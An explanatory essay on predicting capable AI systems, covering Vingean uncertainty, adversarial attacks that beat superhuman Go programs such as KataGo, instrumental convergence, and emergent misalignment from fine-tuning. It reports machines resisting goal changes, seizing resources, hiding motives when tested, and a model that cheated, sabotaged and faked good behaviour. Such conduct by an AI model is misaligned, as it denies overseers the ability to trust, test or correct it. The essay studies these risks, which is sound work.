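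It is unusual to be able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An astronomer forecasts where the planets will be next year by starting from where they are now and calculating forward step by step. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will be heads up after 100 minutes because 100 is even, but the same rule also gives its position at every minute in between. A passenger on the way to the airport can predict arriving there without a rule that gives the turns, or even knowing where in the city the trip began, but they do need to know that the driver wants to get them to their flight, plans well and knows the roads.

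Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* offers this as an answer to the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

The difference can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and in general

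uncertainty = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible results and p is the probability of each. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each of them 5%, the uncertainty is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

For the result of the game, the observer can use Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from players' past results. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

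1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Treating the expected score as a chance of winning, which ignores draws, gives these figures:

| Rating lead | Stronger side's expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A lead of 800 rating points is roughly the gap between a world champion and a good club player. If a game between them lasted 40 moves, and the champion had 20 equally likely options on each move, an observer would have about 173 bits of uncertainty about the champion's moves and 0.08 bits about who would win.

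Giving every move a 5% chance is a crude forecast, but it is well calibrated, meaning that things the observer gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Readers of *Expected Creative Surprises*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, pointed out that calibration guarantees little. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecast of 50% for each side is also calibrated, since exactly half of those predictions come true. A better chess player could narrow down Deep Blue's options. But even with four equally likely moves left, there would be 2 bits of uncertainty about the move, 25 times as much as about the winner.

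### RandomBlue

Arbital argues that an observer's forecast of the result doesn't follow from their forecasts of the moves, using an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, the observer writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. If the observer gives a certain queen sacrifice a 1% chance, RandomBlue plays it one time in a hundred. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players.

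The observer should nevertheless expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If the observer gives every legal move 5%, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. A more skilful forecast would make it a better player, but small chances of a blunder add up over a game. If the observer gives a total of 5% to losing moves on each turn, RandomBlue has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of avoiding them all over 40 turns.

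A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, it has rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the moves the observer thought were best. Since Deep Blue calculates further than the observer, the sacrifice is probably better than it looks, and the opponent's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has only picked the move at random, so the observer was right to think the move was poor, and the opponent can take the queen.

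People who play strong programs reason this way. In July 2026 the South Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, played a three-game match against the program KataGo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, says that when such a program starts a fight or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, its opponents are almost certain it has an answer ready, so they try to avoid fighting.

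RandomBlue is possible only because the observer has limited computing power. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ given m₁) × … × P(mₙ given all the earlier moves)

The observer gives Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability for every move, so each complete game is also equally probable with either player. An observer who could work through every possible game would therefore have to give both players the same chance of winning. A real observer can't do this, and instead holds one belief about the next move and a separate belief, based on Deep Blue's skill, about the result. The two beliefs are inconsistent, but checking them against each other would take far more calculation than anyone could do. With enough computing power, the observer could work out Deep Blue's actual move and give it a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would then play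 exactly like Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky's earlier version of RandomBlue chose its moves at random, using the probabilities he assigned to Kasparov's moves. He wrote that it would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make. One reader objected that if Yudkowsky were sure of that, he would assign those moves zero probability, and RandomBlue would never make them either. That is correct, but a weak player can't be sure which moves are dreadful. Another reader asked how well RandomBlue would play if Kasparov forecast his own moves, and noted that if Kasparov were good enough to solve chess, RandomBlue would be exactly as strong as he was.

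### Working out the moves by hand

A reader of *Vinge's Principle* asked whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its calculations on paper. The program is a list of instructions, and a patient person could follow them one at a time. The reader thought this might mean that Deep Blue is only faster than people, not more intelligent.

Arbital's wording allows for this, since its claim is that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". A person could do the work on paper without a machine, but it would take impractically long. In 1997 Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

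The objection is also consistent with the argument behind the principle. Someone who finished the calculation would know Deep Blue's move and could play it, so they would play as well as Deep Blue, though very slowly and perhaps without knowing why the move was good. In a timed game, it matters little to an opponent whether the difference is called speed or intelligence.

Running a second copy of the program is much more practical. The copy can predict the system's moves exactly if it gets the same inputs and any random choices come out the same way. But people can't use a copy to learn in advance whether a powerful system is safe to run unless they can run the copy somewhere it can do no harm.

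### Where the argument stops

In a simple enough game, a more capable player may be unable to do anything unexpected. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Vinge's principle therefore doesn't apply, and we can't confidently predict that the more capable player will win.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a system capable, either. A program may search among strategies that people find hard to think about and still perform worse than they do. Arbital suggests that most stories about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of tossing a coin. Nobody can predict the individual tosses, but 100 tosses of a fair coin will produce between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. The coin isn't intelligent,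 so perhaps unpredictable steps with a predictable result aren't a sign of intelligence.

The coin is more like RandomBlue than Deep Blue, because the forecast for 100 tosses follows by arithmetic from the forecast for each one. Also, if the first ten tosses are all tails, later tosses won't make up for them, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will look for another way to the airport. Unpredictable steps are therefore much weaker evidence of intelligence than a result that keeps coming about despite obstacles.

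As with the intentional stance, an observer has to know the machine's goal to predict the result. In chess, the rules define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers had built it to win. For most machines, finding out the goal is a large problem in itself. The result also has to be something people can check. Anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a king is in checkmate, but if a machine's task were to make a city happier, observers who agreed that it was extremely capable might still disagree about whether it had succeeded.

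Even an observer who knows the goal can't foresee the side effects. A passenger who is sure of reaching the airport doesn't know whether the driver will get a speeding ticket or splash a cyclist on the way. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner. If they trusted the person who drew it, they could predict a cooler house, but not that some of the gases used in cooling machines would damage the ozone layer.

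Side effects were hardly an issue with Deep Blue, because all it could do was choose chess moves. Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital page on uncontainability in 2015, says that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice can be sure of this because of the program's limits, not its goal. If a system could also send messages and spend money, it might win by paying a bystander to punch its opponent, and a prediction that it would win would still be correct.

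### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The argument also depends on the system being as capable as the observer thinks. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional, but it does make mistakes that people can see. The Future of Life Institute essay still gives a sensible warning when it compares people who think they can spot the mistakes of AlphaGo, an earlier program, to people who think they can see a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

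Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Their attacker learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo rather than against itself. It used KataGo's own neural network to predict replies when looking ahead, a kind of machine aid that Vinge's principle leaves out. The attacker started with a randomly initialised network and practised against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before playing the latest one.

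The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo needs fewer visits than that to beat the best humans. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical losing game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

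The attacker is a terrible Go player, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle because they place all players on a single scale. A large rating lead makes a win very likely against typical opponents, but it doesn't guarantee a win against an opponent that has found a weakness.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. When KataGo leaves a group of stones in danger, an opponent can usually assume there is a good reason, but in these games it had misjudged the danger.

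As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in about three years of playing against KataGo and studying with it. A machine found the weakness first, and people could then understand and use it. The researchers could also predict KataGo's defeat more reliably than KataGo could.

### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began setting up a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, with the ring trick already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

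KataGo's developers kept adding such positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, but in 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work. Another won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A third exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

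Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo almost always beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched further. Nearly all the successful attacks used some variation on the ring. People find these variations similar and easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one by one.

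The third repair changed the program's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might fail to judge large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program reached about the level of the top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

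This makes self-play a more likely cause, though it doesn't rule out every other architecture. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such rings, just as the self-play cooks in Overcooked rarely met a partner who put a plate on the wrong counter. Self-play in Go should in theory lead towards a strategy no opponent can exploit, but training stops long before reaching it.

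In his July 2026 match against KataGo, Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap, and experts thought Shin would do well to win a single game. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and protected his lead. The result shows that a forecast of the winner depends on the terms of the contest as well as on who is stronger. It doesn't suggest that Shin would have a good chance without the handicap.

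KataGo is unusually easy to study because it doesn't learn from one game to the next. An attacker can lose to the same copy thousands of times while looking for a weakness, then exploit it repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself better if it kept learning while it played. A superintelligence might do this and fall for the same trick only once, but a single failure could still cause a disaster if people were relying on it to run a power grid.

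## The paperclip maximiser: what can be predicted about a machine's goals

Deep Blue's goal was clear because its programmers had built it to win at chess. A superintelligence might pursue something that no person has ever wanted. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were capable enough, it might deceive people, gather resources and eventually turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips.

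A paperclip maximiser's goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, is foreign to people but easy to understand. A child who can count could tell which of two worlds the machine would prefer, because it would be the one with more paperclips. Anyone who knew the goal could also explain why the machine was buying steel. Familiar human goals can be much harder to state. Most parents want their children to have good lives, but few could define a good life precisely enough to program it into a machine. Bostrom thinks a paperclip maximiser would be easier to build than a machine with human values.

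### Whether intelligence brings particular goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases. On this view, a very intelligent machine need not conclude that making paperclips is pointless, though people often expect it to.

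David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn everything about ethics and still want only paperclips. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

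In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is reasonably simple and doesn't refer to their own intelligence. He points out that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. Anyone who denies the narrow version has to name a goal that no efficient system could have, even if a human society spent a million years trying to design one. Making paperclips is a poor candidate, since a company could already devote itself to that.

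Armstrong's argument shows that such machines are possible, not that anyone is likely to build them. He accepts that real designers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that a machine won't have good goals just because it is intelligent. The thesis also means that people can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone.

### Designers, templates and shared means

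Bostrom suggests three other ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. One relies on the competence of its designers. If people know what the designers wanted, and have reason to think the designers succeeded, they can predict the machine's final goal before anyone switches it on.

Another way to predict a machine's goals is through inheritance. If engineers made the machine by copying a particular human brain, it might keep that person's motives, provided that neither the copying nor later improvements corrupted them. An observer would need to know whose brain it was because, as Armstrong notes, human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers.

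The remaining method requires almost no knowledge of the final goal. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips next year has a reason to still exist then, even if survival is not one of its final goals. It also has a reason to seek better technology, more resources and greater intelligence.

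Such a machine would also resist having its goal changed. If engineers changed its goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips, which is worse by its current goal. Bostrom considers this motive more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself. A paperclip maximiser might not resist being deleted if a copy with the same goal carried on. In some cases, though, a machine might change its own goals. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it.

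Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources a machine uses. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and then to check the count, each time becoming very slightly more certain that it had succeeded. If using resources carried no penalty and the machine had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

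Bostrom doesn't claim to predict the machine's particular actions, since a superintelligence might find ways to get resources that no person has thought of. A chess player facing Deep Blue has the same kind of uncertainty about its moves.

### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have several goals. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, anyone arguing that machines are likely to disempower humanity must show that the machines would want power enough to accept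 that result.

Thorstad's point matters a great deal if a machine's goals include both making paperclips and, to some degree, leaving people alone. It doesn't help with a pure paperclip maximiser, which has no other goals to limit what it does.

Gallow tests Bostrom's claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, as if nobody had designed them. Each possible history of the world gets a value that shows how well it satisfies Sia. Before the draw, no history has a higher expected value than any other, each value is as likely to fall above the average as below it by the same amount, and learning one value reveals nothing about the rest. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value:

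expected value of A = Σ P(W if A) × D(W)

where the sum runs over every history W, P is its probability if Sia chooses A, and D is its value to Sia.

Gallow proves that, for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, so if it can only gather resources or dance the Macarena, the odds are even. With three or more options, some can be slightly more likely than others to be the best. A gamble on many outcomes tends to mix ones Sia would love with ones it would hate, so its expected value is usually near the average. An option with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

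If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an option has a standard deviation of

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A certain outcome gives σ, while four equally likely outcomes give only half of that. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, a 33% chance of choosing the next and a 29% chance of choosing the last.

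This doesn't obviously make any of Bostrom's instrumental goals more likely. If Sia improved its own intelligence, it might leave more to chance, since it can't know what it would decide afterwards. Gallow finds no general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources.

### Keeping one's desires

He does find that Sia tends to preserve its desires. In a simple case, Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. Before choosing, it can keep its present desires or replace them with desires that favour *a*.

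If Sia changes its desires, it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever prize it now prefers. So there are three possible histories: Sia changes its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *a*, or keeps them and gets *b*. It will change only if it prefers the first history to both others. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that Sia keeps its desires is two in three.

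By the same arithmetic, Sia is more likely to keep its options open. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will wait.

But an agent that wants more choices later doesn't necessarily want to stay alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so if Sia's desires are random, it will probably play. Real machines will seldom face such a decision, but the example shows that the result depends on the situation as well as on the agent.

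Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### What the random choices leave out

A common reply is that these models have little bearing on the actions that concern Bostrom, namely those that put an agent in a better position to act later. Suppose a machine can bring about four outcomes with its present equipment and another 96 if it first builds a factory. For any two of the 100 outcomes, the machine is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow proves. Yet its favourite outcome has a 96% chance of requiring the factory.

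Gallow's results are compatible with this, because choosing the factory is like waiting for a better prize. The preference for certainty he describes would count against the factory if it might fail. The dispute is about whether resources usually make possible many outcomes that a machine would care about, and how risky those resources are to acquire.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model in which nearly every agent gathers resources. Its simplest example is a universe made of regions, each a row of symbols that can be 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it may give more weight to some regions than others.

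Suppose that people live in a region that reads 1010, and that the agent cares only about a different region, which reads 0000. It will burn all four symbols in the people's region and use the energy to turn its own region into 1111. If it cared about the people's region as well, it would still burn some symbols there or turn the 0s into 1s, so people who liked 1010 would lose it in either case.

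Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove, more generally, that an agent that cares somewhat about a region will still exploit it if the region's resources improve the rest of the universe by more than the region matters to the agent. The agent will trade with the inhabitants only while it gains more from trade than from taking their resources. They argue that a superintelligence could use the resources of both Earth and space, in response to the suggestion that it would ignore Earth. Earth's resources include sunlight, which delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land.

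In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the conclusion follows easily from the assumptions that extra resources never harm the agent, that some actions produce more resources than they use, and that the agent cares only about the final state of the regions. Gallow's Sia can also care about how it reaches that state. If it enjoyed calculating digits of π, it might not want to stop to dismantle humanity. The model is therefore good evidence about a ruthless maximiser, but not about every possible agent. It also treats the agent as separate from its universe, so it can represent self-preservation only crudely.

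### How to count possible goals

A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 has a similar weakness. It implies that, in certain decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it.

Thorstad replies by imagining that engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The machine could move freely among these states but never leave the network. Under Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most rewards would then favour going to Dreamland and staying there, so people could make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about it. If a sensible machine would instead treat all these states as much the same as being off, the number of states is a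 poor guide to what it will do. The same objection applies to the factory example, since its 96 extra outcomes might be paperclips that differ only in shade.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but often can't predict a choice. For example, whether a gold mine or a university library would give a machine more power depends on the machine's goals. The thesis is more useful when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. It may therefore be a better guide to what a machine would do if it could take over the world than to its everyday choices.

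### More resources rather than what

On the account Sharadin finds most promising in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. For example, for almost any goal a man named Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it by eating people than by eating poison. This gives Brett a reason to eat people rather than poison, but nobody needs to fear him unless those are his only options.

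Likewise, a machine with almost any goal would do better to gather enormous resources than none. But it could usually gather a moderate amount instead, which for many goals is just as good. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one.

Bostrom's machine with 32 paperclips is a partial answer, because an agent that always wants to be slightly surer of success can use extra resources even when its goal is small. But this requires a peculiar kind of agent and resources it can get with almost no effort or risk. For goals without a limit, such as calculating π, Sharadin replies that having vast resources would help but trying to get them might not, because the attempt could fail disastrously. This is reasonable for a machine that faces serious opposition, but much less reassuring for one so far ahead of everyone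 else that it would run little risk.

All these arguments treat the machine's goals as unknown or random. As Gallow says, a machine trained to do a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. People may therefore do better to ask how the designers shaped the machine.

### Goals that come from training

Bostrom describes a goal that programmers set, but developers of current language models train the assistant character that the model plays, rather than writing goals into its code. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they may use examples of good conversations, ratings from people or a written description of how the assistant should behave. Developers know what they rewarded, but they can't tell from that alone what the model learned to pursue.

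Training can go wrong in two ways, and Thorstad gives examples of both. Sometimes the reward doesn't quite match what the designers want. A program rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. In other cases the reward is right, but the program learns a different goal that happened to work during training. A program trained to open chests with keys learned to seek keys, and when there were plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests.

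Thorstad doubts that language models would make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale, because they understand human morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model can describe a method of addition that it doesn't use, so its account of what it would do is weak evidence of how it will act. A model can also understand what people want without wanting it, which is the point of the orthogonality thesis.

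In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how unpredictable the effects of training can be. They retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said the flawed code was for a computer security class.

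The code was just as insecure in the security class, so the flaws can't fully explain the change. The model may have learned what kind of character would give someone bad code without telling them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that the retraining weakens the model's earlier safety training. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to show a character trait in one field also showed it in others, such as health advice and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over more strongly than malice. This fits the learned-character explanation, since weakened safety training wouldn't obviously produce flattery in one model and fabrication in another.

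### Whether a trained character carries over

If a character spreads in a regular way, people might be able to predict how far. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) retrained five fairly small models on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports. They used another model to judge how often the retrained models gave unsafe answers in the same field and in others, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to flatter users, and repeated all these experiments with different training settings.

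The rates in any two fields followed roughly the same line, whichever model they used:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly behaviour in the two fields is linked. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would then give unsafe answers about home repairs about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 50%.

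These lines fitted the data well, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of fields (1 is a perfect fit). On the harder test of predicting a model that was left out when the line was drawn, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe answers. In one exception, a model's unsafe medical answers rose with a slope of only 0.16 after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

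Mukherjee and colleagues also limited the spread of unsafe behaviour by retraining only the last three layers of a network. The slope from medicine to home repairs was then 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they retrained only the first three. Flattery spread almost completely in both cases.

This is encouraging for predicting a model's conduct, but the forecast needs a line for the field in question, which requires testing other models there first. A line relating medicine to home repairs can't be used to predict how a model would behave if it ran a power station. The experiments also spread bad habits on purpose, whereas Bostrom's appeal to competent designers depends on whether a good character carries over to situations those designers never tested.

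Other evidence on how traits spread is mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks and went on to commit sabotage and fake good behaviour. In other experiments, describing an unwanted trait in the training prompt made it less likely to appear elsewhere. Betley and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mentioned a security class. Designers therefore have some control over how far a trait spreads, but nobody has yet systematically explained why some traits spread much further than others.

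### When actions are easier to predict than goals

As with Deep Blue, people would know a paperclip maximiser's goal but would find its actions harder to predict, because it could achieve that goal in many ways.

With today's assistants, by contrast, people can often predict the behaviour without knowing the goal. Someone who has used one every day for a year can guess how it will reply to a request for a polite email, down to some of the phrases, but may have no idea what it is ultimately aiming at, or whether it has a final goal. They are predicting from its past behaviour, which works as long as the requests stay much the same.

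Two machines with very different goals could behave identically for years. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π, and which helps people because doing so is currently the best way to get more computers. Another machine might help people because it cares about them. If the π machine found that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop helping at once, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier behaviour.

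Armstrong suggests that a system has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, its goal is probably to make ice cream. By that standard, a long record of routine work is poor evidence of a machine's goals, because the starting points were all alike. People would learn more by putting the machine in situations where helping them and calculating π require different actions.

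A sufficiently capable machine might recognise such a test and, if it wanted to keep its goal, would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. People can use instrumental reasoning to help predict a machine's motives, but the same reasoning implies that the machine may hide them. Researchers could look inside the machine instead. Anthropic's researchers did this when they found a model's hidden preference for chocolate in recipes, although they had put that preference there themselves.

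## Brain emulation: whether a copied human mind would be easier to understand

Good behaviour doesn't reveal a machine's aims, and training doesn't reliably give it the aims its designers intended. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, might avoid both problems if people copy a mind whose aims they already know. It is the strongest case for deliberately sharing human architecture, because the copy would also have the person's memories, language and habits.

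Suppose engineers copied the brain of a retired nurse. Her friends have known her for forty years, and they know that she is honest about money, hates being rushed and would never leave a frightened patient alone. If the copy were good enough, it would have the same traits. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance. Her friends could also predict the copy by simulation, asking themselves what they would do in its place. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) mentions, but doesn't examine, the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

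### Scanning, reconstructing and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan against which researchers still measure progress. First, technicians preserve a brain chemically, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices through a microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought this would require a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods the person would have to be dead. Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect and estimates how each connection behaves. Finally, a computer calculates how activity spreads through the network. A virtual body and surroundings supply sights and sounds and respond to the copy's movements.

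Sandberg and Bostrom also define what counts as success. A brain is in some state x, which changes according to a rule f, and it produces speech and movement according to a rule g:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t))

output(t) = g(x(t))

A model could match a brain's outputs while following quite different internal rules. An emulation must follow the same rules as the brain, although it may store the brain's states in another form. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The imitation is therefore most likely to go wrong in new situations, where people most need to know what a machine will do.

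The copy doesn't need to track every atom if small-scale details don't affect what happens on a larger scale. For example, a program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in the computer's memory but not the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because small details change the larger flow. Nobody knows whether a brain can be, or at what scale. Most guesses at the workshop ranged from the firing of individual neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

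Even an excellent copy wouldn't do exactly what the original would have done. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow, so the nurse and her copy might soon be having different conversations. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original. Her friends could therefore predict a good copy about as well as they could predict her.

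Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers could copy a brain without learning how its parts produce intelligence, just as someone who can't read Russian can photocopy a Russian novel. The engineers would still need to know how the parts work and affect one another. People would understand the copy as they understand each other, through its reasons and feelings, but its inner workings could remain as obscure as those of any brain.

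### Virtual flies

Nobody has yet emulated even a fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest brain map so far, which came out in September 2026 and covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Because it includes the nerve cord, which works roughly like a spinal cord, researchers can now follow the wiring from the brain towards the legs.

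Such a wiring map, or connectome, leaves a lot out. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying each connection count by the same constant. The model is crude, but it reproduces some of the brain activity behind feeding and grooming.

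In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a video in which the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly, and the news drew millions of views.

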